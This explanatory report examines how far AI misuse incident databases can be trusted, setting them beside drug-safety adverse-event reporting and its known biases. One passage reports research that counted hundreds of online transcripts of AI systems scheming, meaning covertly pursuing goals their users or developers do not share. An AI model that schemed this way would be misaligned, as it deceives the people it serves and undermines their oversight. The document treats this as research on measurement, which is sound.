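# Evidence standards for AI misuse incident reports from interested parties

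## AI misuse reports, incident databases and drug-safety reporting

People use artificial intelligence (AI) to clone voices for phone scams, fake videos of politicians, write phishing emails and break into computer networks. Most of what the public knows about this misuse comes from individual reports, such as an AI company's description of accounts it has banned, a security firm's write-up of an attack, a victim's lawsuit, a newspaper story or a ministry's warning. Whoever published each report chose to do so, and usually had a stake in whether readers believed it. Several organisations collect such reports in public databases, where researchers search and count them.

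Medicine has an older system of the same kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds millions of unverified reports of bad reactions to drugs, the earliest from 1969, and its staff have had decades to work out what conclusions such reports can support. The AI databases are far younger and smaller, and some researchers who study them now borrow methods from public health.

### Terms

Suppose a man gets a call from someone using a clone of his daughter's voice. The caller, pretending to be her, says she is in jail and needs bail money, and he wires it.

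The call is an example of *AI misuse*, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. The cloning software may have worked as its makers intended. Atherton and McGregor (2026) separate misuse from failure in this way in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. Using a deepfake (a convincing synthetic imitation of a real person) in a scam is misuse. If a legal drafting tool invents precedents and a lawyer then files them in court, that is a failure.

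The *incident* is the underlying event, here the call and the lost money. A *report* is one document that describes it, such as the police bulletin or the story in the local paper. An incident may have hundreds of reports or only one. The *originating source* is the party whose own observation a claim rests on. The father is the originating source for what the voice said, even after forty outlets have carried the story. The originating source for the claim that software produced the voice is whoever examined a recording, if anyone did. An *interested party* is someone who reports an incident and gains or loses money, customers, legal position or influence depending on whether people believe the report. Examples are a firm that sells voice-clone detectors and retells the story on its website, and the father, if he is suing his bank to get the money back. Such an interest is a reason to check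 the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

The boundaries of these definitions are unclear. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, points out that misuse overlaps with computer security once a model has guardrails. If a company's hosted model answers a request that it should have refused, the company has also had a security incident. It is harder to define the limits of a campaign than of a phone call. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe disinformation operations that run for years across several platforms. Some reporting is detailed enough to isolate one episode, such as a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, while other reporting covers only the campaign as a whole. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose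 AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025.

### The two main public databases

In spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the monitor and defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The sixfold difference in incidents has a lot to do with how the two collections gather material.

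The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. By May 2026 the database had 6,173 reports, an average of about four per incident. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors send in articles they have read about incidents rather than reporting something they witnessed. Some also run keyword alerts or search the foreign press.

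An editor first checks whether the database already has the event. If it does, the new document joins the existing record; a later lawsuit or a regulator's letter about the same event does not create a second incident. If it does not, the editor asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can one identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm? The working test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
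4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

The fourth question would exclude from the database many of the misuse attempts that AI companies block with their own filters, because a built-in safeguard that works as designed usually does not count as a near miss. If a bank clerk stops the father's transfer, however, the call counts as a near miss because the clerk is independent of the AI system.

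The fifth question deliberately sets a low bar. Atherton and McGregor describe the database as a record of publicly documented allegations, whose editors do not independently adjudicate every factual claim. Editors signal doubt through wording ("allegedly", "reportedly"), and they may reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. For a new incident's main document, they prefer primary sources (regulators' notices, court filings, official investigations and company disclosures), many of which interested parties write. The guide acknowledges that an institution's own document can be authoritative about what the institution did and still be self-protective about who was responsible.

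The OECD monitor uses software to sort news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". Language models then screen the events that carry an AI-related tag. A small model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one uses a summary to label the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as country and severity from three articles, which the system picks by the ranking of their outlets.

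The last step is a search for duplicates. The software turns each summary into a list of numbers, finds the ten existing entries with the most similar lists, and uses a model to check whether any of them describes the same event. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become separate entries.

No step in this process examines the event itself. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the articles, and a press release rewritten by ten outlets gets ten votes on the label. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm. The OECD's definition has no such qualifier and covers events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, even though its entries rest on unverified news.

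An entry in the monitor is also less often a single event than an entry in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues searched both for 2025 cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. These cases are failures rather than misuse, but misuse entries follow the same pattern. The monitor returned 77 matches, which came down to three individual cases after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The database returned twelve matches, six of them individual cases. The OECD's own study of the monitor, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, treats the data as a record of media coverage, which seems right.

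### What an event must pass through

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between an event and its entry in a database.

The first is detection, which requires that the harm occurs and that someone is in a position to notice it. The father finds out when he reaches his real daughter, but the audience of a covert propaganda account may never find out, and most failed attacks go unreported.

The next filter is attribution, which the paper describes as recognising the harm as an AI failure. That description fits a car crash better than a fraud. In a misuse case, somebody has to realise that AI was involved at all, and the father may think he encountered a skilled human mimic. People also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for things that humans did unaided. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that a detection tool's output may not be enough to justify stating as fact that a clip is AI-generated.

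Then someone must make a record that survives. The father's phone probably kept no audio. If the scammers used a commercial voice service, that company may have the request in its logs, but it has no particular reason to connect the request with a theft.

A reporter's interests most directly affect what it discloses. The bank may prefer to keep an incident quiet, while the maker of clone detectors will want it known. Governments withhold some terrorism cases for national security. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that today's incident databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an AI agent's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces while working), because they are voluntary. The best evidence of what the AI contributed therefore tends to stay with the developer.

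The fifth filter is capture, or whether the database picks up the report. For the AI Incident Database, this depends heavily on what a hundred or so people happen to read. For the OECD monitor, it depends heavily on what Event Registry covers and tags. The last filter is scope. The AI Incident Database normally excludes laboratory demonstrations of attacks and aggregate claims that can't be traced to identifiable events, so a security vendor's statistic about thousands of cloned-voice calls would not be recorded as an incident.

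The losses multiply. If $p_1$ is the share of events that pass the first filter, $p_2$ the share of those that pass the second, and so on, then

$$P(\text{entry}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6.$$

Modest differences in how often events pass each filter are enough to produce a very lopsided record. In an invented example, two kinds of misuse are equally common, but events of one kind pass each of six filters 90% of the time, while events of the other pass each filter 50% of the time. About 53% of the first kind and fewer than 2% of the second would reach the database, so the first would look about 34 times as common. Dramatic, English-language cases with a vocal victim are the most likely to be recorded, which is one of several known biases.

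### Spontaneous reports of drug reactions

Drug regulators also receive a filtered set of reports. *Spontaneous reporting* systems collect reports from whoever chooses to send them, without sampling and without knowing how many people were exposed. The American system grew out of disasters. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) begins its history with Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested medicine that killed more than 100 people and led Congress in 1938 to require evidence of safety before sale. Amendments in 1962 required companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA.

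The resulting database is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, or FAERS. De, an FDA official, explains in the slides *FDA Drug Topics* that doctors, pharmacists and patients may report voluntarily to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must forward any report it receives. By March 2022 FAERS held more than 24 million reports and was growing by over two million a year. In 2026 the agency began to replace it with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for all the products it regulates. RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* dates the change to 11 March. The FDA still offers the drug data under the FAERS name.

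CU Anschutz's *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, a guide to the data from the University of Colorado's medical campus, notes that the FDA accepts reports into FAERS without proof that the product caused the event. The patient's illness or another drug may have caused it. The FDA accepts such reports because it wants to find harms that nobody has thought to look for. A doctor who has seen one strange case of liver failure cannot show what caused it, so a system that required proof would exclude the report. Forty such reports from forty doctors who do not know one another are worth investigating. The FDA makes the same argument for its new platform, saying that the reports have limitations but that clusters of them might point to previously unknown risks.

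A cluster of this kind is called a *signal*, and it opens an inquiry. Clinical reviewers evaluate the reports, and the agency may then change a drug's label, restrict its use or, rarely, take it off the market, according to NCATS's *Assist With Monitoring Safety*. The low standard for accepting reports is tolerable because trained people with legal powers follow them up. The AI databases have a similarly low standard but no equivalent reviewers. Their editors can compare documents, but they cannot order a company to hand over its logs.

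What spontaneous reports cannot give is a rate. The number of reports is roughly

$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{rate of harm} \times \text{reporting propensity},$$

where *exposure* is the number of people who took the drug and *reporting propensity* is the probability that someone notices and reports a given harm. FAERS contains only the left-hand side. Say that a drug has 100 reports. Perhaps 100,000 people took it, one in 100 came to harm, and a tenth of those cases reached the FDA. Or perhaps ten million took it, one in 50,000 came to harm, and half the cases reached the FDA. Both stories yield 100 reports, and the first drug is 500 times as dangerous. Duplicates distort the left-hand side as well, since a patient and a manufacturer may both file the same case, and De lists media attention and class-action lawsuits among the things that influence reporting.

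Mengesha and colleagues make the same three-way split for AI incidents, and misuse is the hardest case. A drug company at least knows how much it has sold, but attackers do not disclose how often they try. When the researchers applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either.

### Proposals for adverse-event reporting in AI

Several groups want an AI reporting system that is closer to the FDA's than the existing databases are. According to Gailmard and colleagues, Guha and colleagues (2023) proposed mandatory disclosure of adverse events, and Dai and colleagues (2025) are among those who have proposed structured incident reporting. Wei and Heim find the literature on AI governance generally supportive.

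The main argument is that developers and regulators don't know enough. Developers test a model before release, but people then use it in ways nobody tested, and Gailmard and colleagues expect some patterns of misuse to become visible only through repeated real-world use. Regulators also know much less than the companies do. In the paper's example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned publicly in 2023 that AI could raise the risk of biological weapons, but the internal studies behind the warning stayed private, so outsiders could neither confirm nor dismiss the claim. Cost is also part of the argument, because licensing and audits need staff, and the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, when Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone came to $4 billion.

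They propose a hybrid system in which developers would have to report a short, tightly defined list of severe events and everyone else could report voluntarily. They want the list short because broad or vague duties produce many poor reports. They also want protection for people who come forward. Pilots who report to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, for instance, get immunity from some enforcement actions. A few jurisdictions have since passed narrow reporting duties for AI.

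For misuse, there is a stronger case for hearing from both groups than the paper makes. In the cloned-voice scam, the company that runs the voice service may have a record of the request but not know about the theft, while the father knows about the theft but has never seen the request. Together, their reports could establish what happened. But both reports would still come from interested parties, even if the law required them.

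## Biases known from drug-safety reporting and their counterparts in AI misuse reports

Drug regulators also receive reports from interested parties, including law firms that file them for clients who are suing. Researchers have studied for decades how this distorts the record, mostly using one statistic, and have named several of the distortions.

### The reporting odds ratio

A regulator that doesn't know how many people took a drug can still compare reports with one another. The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) measures how much more often an event appears in reports about one drug than in reports about all other drugs. To calculate it, researchers sort the reports into four groups:

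| | Event of interest | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | $a$ | $b$ |
| All other drugs | $c$ | $d$ |

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{a \times d}{b \times c}$$

In an invented example, a new painkiller has 1,000 reports, of which 40 describe liver failure. All other drugs together have 10,000 reports, of which 100 describe liver failure. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is (40 × 9,900) / (960 × 100), or 4.1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 to 6.0. In *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a common rule that there is a signal if at least three reports describe the event and the lower end of the interval is above 1. The painkiller meets both conditions. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues also caution that a high ROR shows that the event makes up a larger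 share of reports for that drug than for other drugs, but cannot establish how often the event happens or what caused it.

Now suppose a law firm filed 30 of the 40 reports. Without them, $a$ is 10, the ROR is 1.0 (0.5 to 2.0), and there is no signal, even though the painkiller is equally safe in both cases.

Each of the four counts depends both on what happened and on what people reported. If $p_a$ is the number of reports per real event in group $a$, and likewise for the other groups, then

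$$\text{ROR}_{\text{observed}} = \text{ROR}_{\text{complete reporting}} \times \frac{p_a \times p_d}{p_b \times p_c}.$$

If doctors report one in ten liver failures regardless of which drug the patient took, $p_a$ and $p_c$ are both 0.1 and cancel out. The ROR is biased when something changes reporting in one group more than in the others.

The same table for AI products could have one company's voice-cloning service in the top row and phone fraud in the first column, but it would be much harder to fill in. The father in the cloned-voice scam never learned which software the caller used, so his report can't be assigned to either row.

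### Under-reporting

Doctors fail to report a reaction when they don't connect it with the drug, when they are busy, or when the reaction seems too mild or familiar to be worth the paperwork. The last reason matters most for interpreting the reports, because it makes the unreported reactions different from the reported ones.

Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, looked for this pattern in 5,967 reactions to five drugs during their first two years on the market. The researchers worked for the manufacturer, Chugai, and used its database. For the first six months after a launch, Japanese companies must send representatives to hospitals regularly to ask about reactions. After those months, the ratio of serious to non-serious reports was higher for all five drugs. The likely explanation is that once the regular questioning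 ended, doctors kept reporting serious reactions but reported fewer of the mild ones. The mix of reactions may also have changed, which the study could not rule out because it had no patient numbers. But the researchers note that high-risk patients tend to receive a new drug early, which would have lowered the ratio over time.

A study like this can show that reporting is selective, but not how many reactions go unreported. Measuring that requires a second count that doesn't depend on reports, such as one from a search of hospital records.

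The AI databases are selective in the same way, favouring dramatic cases. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, attribute this to the databases' reliance on news, but they present the explanation as a reasonable assumption and don't measure it.

Under-reporting is probably worse for misuse than for drugs, because a patient with liver failure usually sees a doctor, while the targets of covert misuse may never notice it. This is also an inference, and there is no obvious equivalent of hospital records to test it against. Police files might serve for fraud, but they are also collections of reports and so can miss unreported cases.

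### The Weber effect

The *Weber effect* is named after J. Weber, who published an article on reactions to anti-inflammatory drugs in 1984. Reports about a new drug climb for a year or two after launch and then decline, even if people keep using it. Doctors watch a new drug closely and lose interest in reactions they have seen before. If the pattern is general, comparing reports on a two-year-old drug with those on a ten-year-old one will make the newer drug look worse than it is.

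The Weber effect doesn't appear to be general. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) examined 334,984 FAERS reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. For most of the drugs, reports rose for about three quarters and then levelled off, with no later decline.

AdverseEvents (2014), the company behind this study, announced in a press release that the study "debunks" the Weber effect. The company ran a platform for analysing FAERS data, so it stood to gain if a well-known objection to that data was wrong. That is a reason to check the study's method closely. The study counted reports without dividing them by sales, which is a weakness because if a drug's sales keep growing while reports stay level, reports per patient are falling. Such a fall is much of what Weber described. The study is therefore good evidence against a peak in the raw count but weaker evidence against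 declining vigilance.

Other studies also find the effect in some cases but not others. *Diverging Safety Signals* analyzed European reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy. Reports on nusinersen peaked at the end of its second year, but reports on the other two drugs did not follow this pattern. In Japan, Matsuda and colleagues found that reports on three of their five drugs peaked within six months, while company representatives were still making their visits. They had no comparison drug without visits, but the timing suggests that a peak depends partly on how hard people look for side effects.

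The AI counterpart would be a burst of misuse reports after a company releases a new model, as journalists and security researchers probe it for weaknesses, then move on when the next one comes out. The analogy is imperfect because a drug's molecule stays the same, while an AI company may tighten a model's safeguards a week after launch and retire the model within a year. A fall in reports could therefore mean that the company fixed the problem, that users left for a newer model, or that the people filing reports lost interest. Comparing models at the same age removes some of the distortion but doesn't show which explanation is right.

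### Notoriety bias and stimulated reporting

*Stimulated reporting* is a rise in reports caused by publicity, warnings or lawsuits, with no matching rise in harm. *Notoriety bias* is the error this causes in comparisons. Publicity about one drug and one reaction mostly increases $a$ in the table, which raises the ROR.

In *Impact of Safety Alerts on Measures of Disproportionality in Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, Pariente, Gregoire and Fourrier-Reglat (2007) calculated RORs in France's national database before and after four safety alerts. One alert warned that pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, could damage heart valves. The database held no reports of valve disease with pergolide before the alert and 63 after it.

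The alert clearly changed reporting, but the 63 reports may still have been correct. Doctors may have started examining patients' hearts and found damage that was already there, in which case the earlier count of zero was misleading. A jump after a warning shows that at least one of the two counts is a poor guide to harm, but telling which requires other evidence.

Most studies that found an effect of this kind looked at a single drug or a small group of drugs, and researchers may well choose drugs with a famous scare. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) ran a broader test on 100 drugs for which the FDA had issued alerts. For the 43 drugs with enough earlier data for a control, they set a sham alert date five quarters before the real one, then compared reports in the two quarters before each date with those in the two quarters after it. Reports rose by at least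 half for 7 of the 43 drugs after the real alert and for 7 after the sham one.

AdverseEvents paid for this study too, and employed most of its authors. The method also has a problem, which shows up in a second analysis of 61 pairs of a drug and the specific harm named in the alert. Over four quarters, the median number of reports fell by 4.8% after real alerts and rose by 59.3% after sham ones. The year after a sham alert is the year just before the real one. Reports of the harm were apparently rising before the FDA acted, which may be why it acted. A real alert would have to cause a very large jump in reports to stand out against such a control.

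Still, a smaller study that used no sham alerts, *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database*, had a similar result. It covered 31 drugs. After an alert or a label change, reports increased for 11 drugs and fell or stayed level for 20, while the ROR rose for 14 and fell for 17. Neither change was statistically significant. The typical alert seems to have little effect on reporting, but Hoffman and colleagues accept that some alerts have a profound effect. They list earlier studies that found one, including an Italian study in which three of four regulatory warnings increased reporting.

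One AI measurement bears on this, though it concerns failures of AI systems rather than misuse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers don't share. From more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. Because growing interest in scheming could also have increased reports, the researchers counted posts that discussed it, and these rose 1.7-fold. If reports rose in proportion to discussion, the remaining increase would be about 2.9-fold (4.9 divided by 1.7). That could reflect more scheming, more people using AI agents, or a growing habit of posting screenshots.

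The same check would work for misuse. Someone who sees a rise in reported voice-clone scams can count how often people mention voice cloning in general and see whether the rise began before or after a widely covered case. Sham dates are also easy to try on an incident database.

Publicity can distort misuse reports more than drug reports. A doctor who reads an alert about the drug pergolide knows which patients take it, but a scam victim has no comparable record of whether AI was used. News about voice cloning may be enough to make a victim who suspected a human mimic suspect AI instead. Coverage can therefore raise the count both by bringing missed cases to light and by creating false ones, and the two look the same in the database.

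### Spillover to similar products

Publicity about one drug can also increase reports about related drugs, which *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* calls the ripple effect. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study by FDA researchers which found that reports of severe muscle breakdown increased sharply for statins as a class after a warning about one of them, the cholesterol drug cerivastatin. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* also found that reports of a side effect increased when a drug was in the news, both for that drug and for others that act in the same way.

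Spillover is sometimes justified. Drugs in one class often share a mechanism, so a doctor who hears about muscle damage from one statin has good reason to ask patients on another. But the first warning prompted all of the extra reports, so they aren't independent evidence that the whole class is dangerous.

By analogy, publicity about fraud with one company's voice cloner should also lead reporters to look at its competitors, which probably have the same weakness. But AI reports can also name the wrong product, which is rarer with drugs because a prescription names the drug. A victim or a journalist may call any chatbot by the name of the best-known one. That product would then collect reports that belong to others, and its share of reported incidents would partly reflect how well known it is.

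### Masking

In *masking*, many reports about one drug hide a signal for another because they enter the comparison group. The painkiller in the earlier example had an ROR of 4.1. If a different drug brings in 900 more reports of liver failure, $c$ rises from 100 to 1,000 and the painkiller's ROR drops to 0.4. The painkiller now seems to have fewer liver problems than average, although none of its own reports has changed.

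Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, measured masking in 20.7 million FAERS reports from 2004 to mid-2026. They were studying osteonecrosis outside the jaw, a condition in which bone dies because it loses its blood supply. They chose 34 drugs with no plausible connection to it, such as antihistamines and blood-pressure pills. With a fair comparison group, the RORs of these drugs should scatter around 1. All 34 were below 1, and the median was 0.16.

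The researchers then deleted every report that named one of two groups of drugs as a suspect: certain bone-strengthening drugs, which mostly affect the jaw, and HIV drugs that were the subject of lawsuits. The median for the 34 harmless drugs rose to 0.38. It rose to 0.44 when they also deleted reports that named glucocorticoid steroids, a well-established cause of the disease. Deleting the reports on the first two groups also roughly doubled the RORs of the remaining drugs (the steroid prednisone's went from 8.1 to 19.4), and 43 more drug names counted as signals. Most of these were drugs for cancer, transplants and other conditions in which the illness itself, or steroids given alongside, could explain the bone damage, so masking had probably hidden few new dangers.

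The same distortion can occur in a database of AI misuse when categories are reported as shares of the total. If AI-assisted break-ins double in a year from 50 reports to 100 while deepfake scams rise from 150 to 900, break-ins fall from 25% of the total to 10%, and a chart of percentages makes them appear to be declining. Recalculating the shares without the largest category is a quick test for this.

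The AI databases may also be subject to a kind of masking that FAERS isn't. In the AI Incident Database, a wave of deepfake stories can take up time that contributors and editors would have spent on other cases. Those cases never get an entry, so no recalculation can recover them, whereas the painkiller's 40 reports were still in the system and could be counted.

### Reports generated by lawsuits

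Lawsuits produce the largest distortions in this literature. Law firms look for patients who took a drug and had a certain injury, and reports about those patients then reach the FDA, often years after the injury. The firms have no reason to look for patients who had the same injury on some other drug, so the extra reports inflate $a$, the number of reports that pair the drug with the injury.

Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, is the most thoroughly examined case. American patients sued over bone and kidney damage. Qi and colleagues found that the drug's reporting odds ratio for osteonecrosis was 157.9 across all FAERS reports, but 6.33 in reports from health professionals alone. Lawyers had filed 5,937 of the 7,027 cases (84.5%), compared with 2.6% of reports across FAERS as a whole.

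The researchers tried deleting the lawyers' reports, but they did not simply trust what was left. Of the 47 drugs that had met four statistical criteria for a signal, 46, including tenofovir, still met all four after the deletion. But FAERS identifies lawyers by an occupation code on each report, and a law firm's case doesn't always carry the code. The client may file as a consumer, or the report may arrive through the manufacturer with the occupation left blank. The code therefore gives a minimum for the number of reports that lawsuits produced. For tenofovir, deleting the lawyer-coded cases leaves 1,090, of which health professionals filed 148. Nobody can tell from the database how many of the people behind the other 942 were recruited by a law firm.

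Qi and colleagues used reports from health professionals as their main check because this doesn't depend on lawyers identifying themselves. They also calculated the reporting odds ratio (ROR) in Canada and Japan, where lawyers file far fewer reports of this kind.

| Reports used | Tenofovir cases | ROR (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| US, all reporters | 7,027 | 157.9 (153.4–162.6) |
| US, health professionals only | 148 | 6.33 (5.38–7.45) |
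| Canada | 3 | 6.24 (2.00–19.4) |
| Japan | 18 | 10.5 (6.60–16.8) |

The American figure for all reporters has by far the narrowest confidence interval but is almost certainly the least accurate. A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for who decided to report. The Canadian estimate rests on three cases and would be nearly worthless alone, but three sources with little lawyer involvement all gave estimates between 6 and 11.

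Despite these lower figures, Qi and colleagues conclude that tenofovir may have a modest real effect and that the data rule out only an enormous one. HIV infection is itself a risk factor for osteonecrosis, and comparing only HIV patients with one another reduced the Japanese ROR to 2.75, which is still above 1. The same restriction left the American figure at 27.5, because the patients whom lawyers recruited had HIV too.

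The lawsuits also inflated the figures for other drugs in the same pill. Counting only health professionals' reports lowered the ROR from 45.8 to 4.79 for emtricitabine and from 38.9 to 2.22 for efavirenz. AI misuse figures could be inflated in the same way if a report about an application built on several companies' models counts against every one of those models.

The acne drug isotretinoin shows that a signal can be very strong with little evidence to support it. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* gives the drug a reporting odds ratio of 579 for inflammatory bowel disease. Legal professionals filed 4,483 of the 5,278 reports (85%). Most reports dated from 2009 to 2014, around the time of several high-profile lawsuits, and there have been fewer than ten a year since 2018.

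Stobaugh and colleagues had found the pattern much earlier, in *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013). They searched 3.3 million FAERS cases from 2003 to 2011 and recorded who filed each one. Lawyers filed 87.8% of the 2,214 bowel-disease cases, according to *Isotretinoin, Acne, and Crohn's Disease*, a critical commentary on the litigation. They filed 3.6% of all reports in the period, according to the trade magazine MedEsthetics. Lawyers also concentrate on the injury in dispute. For muscle and bone problems with the same drug, they filed 19.8% of reports and physicians filed 31.0%, according to *Sex- and age-specific musculoskeletal adverse events of isotretinoin*.

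The strongest evidence against the bowel-disease signal comes from outside the reporting system. In *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Gupta, Ray and colleagues (2025) used patients' medical records, which exist whether or not anyone sues.

Without evidence of that kind, people could wrongly dismiss reports about pentosan polysulfate as well. The drug treats chronic bladder pain, and some long-term users develop damage to the macula, the part of the retina responsible for sharp central vision. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium*, tabulated 4,643 cases in FAERS and found that lawyers had filed 2,286 of them (49.2%). The timing also looks suspicious, with cases rising from 169 in 2019 to 1,026 in each of 2022 and 2023. But Wang and colleagues treat the eye damage as a real and serious risk. Doctors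 had already described it in case series, and observational studies had linked it to long-term use.

The ROR for the most specific eye diagnosis, pigmentary maculopathy, was about 442,000. It is so large because the formula divides by $c$, the number of reports of the condition for all other drugs, which is very small. The width of the published confidence interval implies that $c$ was only about five, against 428 reports for pentosan. The diagnosis is rare enough with other drugs to make the link striking, but the ROR doesn't measure how many users lose their sight, and it doesn't show that pentosan is hundreds of times as dangerous as isotretinoin.

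A large share of reports from lawyers is therefore a poor test of whether a harm is real, though it does show that the size of the signal is unreliable. Mass litigation also does not always lead to a large share of such reports. Lawyers filed only 2.4% of the osteonecrosis reports for testosterone, another drug with a history of mass litigation over other injuries, and the signal remained in reports from health professionals. In 2019, two FDA officials wrote that reports associated with litigation can affect the detection of safety signals (reported in Brennan, 2019, *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*).

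The effect of lawsuits on AI misuse databases is so far inferred by analogy with drug-safety reporting, but the same mechanism could easily apply. If a law firm advertised for victims of cloned-voice fraud in order to sue one voice service, that service would soon appear in many more reports than its competitors. Deleting every record that cites a court complaint would fail for the same reason as deleting lawyer-coded reports in FAERS, because a newspaper interview that the firm arranged with a client would remain and look like ordinary journalism.

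The two checks that worked for tenofovir are harder to apply to AI incidents. FAERS lists each reporter's occupation, so a researcher can quickly select reports from doctors and pharmacists. For AI incidents, someone would have to read the documents and work out who first made the claim and whether anyone without a stake in it had examined the evidence. A comparison between countries needs a country where lawyers recruit few victims, and Qi and colleagues advise measuring this in the data instead of assuming it because there is no famous lawsuit. The comparison also needs matching definitions and at least three cases, which is hard to meet with AI databases that depend so heavily on English-language news.

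Even a perfect filter would have a drawback. Qi and colleagues' rule removed glutamine, a sickle-cell drug, from their list because patients, not health professionals, had filed all 22 of its reports. Those patients may have been mistaken, or their doctors may never have filed a report. Many victims of AI misuse likewise have nobody but a lawyer to report for them.

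## Identifying what each reporter stands to gain

Much of the evidence about a reporter's interest is public. A company's website shows what it sells, court dockets show whom it is suing, and its submissions to legislators show which laws it wants.

The editor can start with what people might do if they believed the report, such as buy a product, sell shares, sue someone or impose sanctions. The editor can then ask how the reporter would fare under each decision. What the reporter stands to gain can change from one claim to the next. If the father in the cloned-voice scam sues his bank for letting the transfer through, he gains by showing that the transfer looked suspicious, and whether the caller used AI matters much less. If he sues a voice-cloning company, his whole case depends on the AI claim.

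The editor should also ask what the reporter would have gained by staying silent. The database lacks reports from parties that gained more by staying silent, and these missing reports distort it as much as exaggerated ones do.

### Six kinds of reporter

These are typical interests, and a particular reporter may have others.

| Reporter | Gains by reporting | Gains by exaggerating | Gains by staying silent |
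|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | A name for openness; influence on policy | Its model looks powerful and its safeguards effective | Avoids lawsuits, regulators and bad press |
| Security vendor | Publicity for its research and products | A bigger threat to sell protection against | Hides its own breaches and the attacks it missed |
| News outlet | Readers; a reputation for exposing wrongdoing | More readers for an alarming story | Saves the cost of reporting; avoids libel suits |
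| Litigant | Damages or a settlement | A larger claim; a link to a defendant that can pay | Privacy; a confidential settlement |
| Government | Public warning; support for sanctions or new powers | A stronger case against an adversary | Protects intelligence sources; hides its own failures |
| Seller of criminal tools | Customers | A higher price for a tool that may not work | Less attention from the police |

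According to *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, a commentary from the research and advisory firm Forrester, security vendors reveal their own breaches only when forced to. Their published cases will therefore lean towards attacks on others. Vendors also co-write academic papers, including one on AI's role in ransomware, and a university's name on the cover can make the commercial interest easy to miss.

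A news outlet can exaggerate with a headline alone. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described five cases of scientists using its model, Claude, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* points out that Anthropic did not assert that the scientists intended harm. The headline of Combs's article, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, presented the possibility as a fact, although it attributed the claim to Anthropic. Some media organisations are also suing AI companies over training data, which gives them a financial reason to think badly of those companies.

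Criminals' boasts reach the databases through other people's reports. Anthropic describes hackers who broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the car chargers in its customers' homes. An extortionist wants the victim to believe this whether or not it is true. Anthropic attributed the claim to the hackers, but a shorter retelling could easily leave that attribution out. People who sell hacking chatbots also have an incentive to exaggerate, since their customers can't easily complain to a consumer regulator.

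### Where the drug comparison fails

A report that a painkiller damages the liver usually hurts the drug's maker, so the company has a reason to play it down. The company must still forward the report to the FDA. An editor who assumed that AI companies have the same incentive would treat a company's report of misuse as something it was reluctant to admit.

But misuse reports can also benefit the company, because the abilities that make an AI model useful to a hacker also make it useful to paying customers. In another case, Anthropic reported that hackers copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let software log in as a user, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". A security manager may take that as a warning, but an investor may see evidence that AI agents can replace a team of engineers. A misuse report can also support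 a law that the company wants or damage a competitor.

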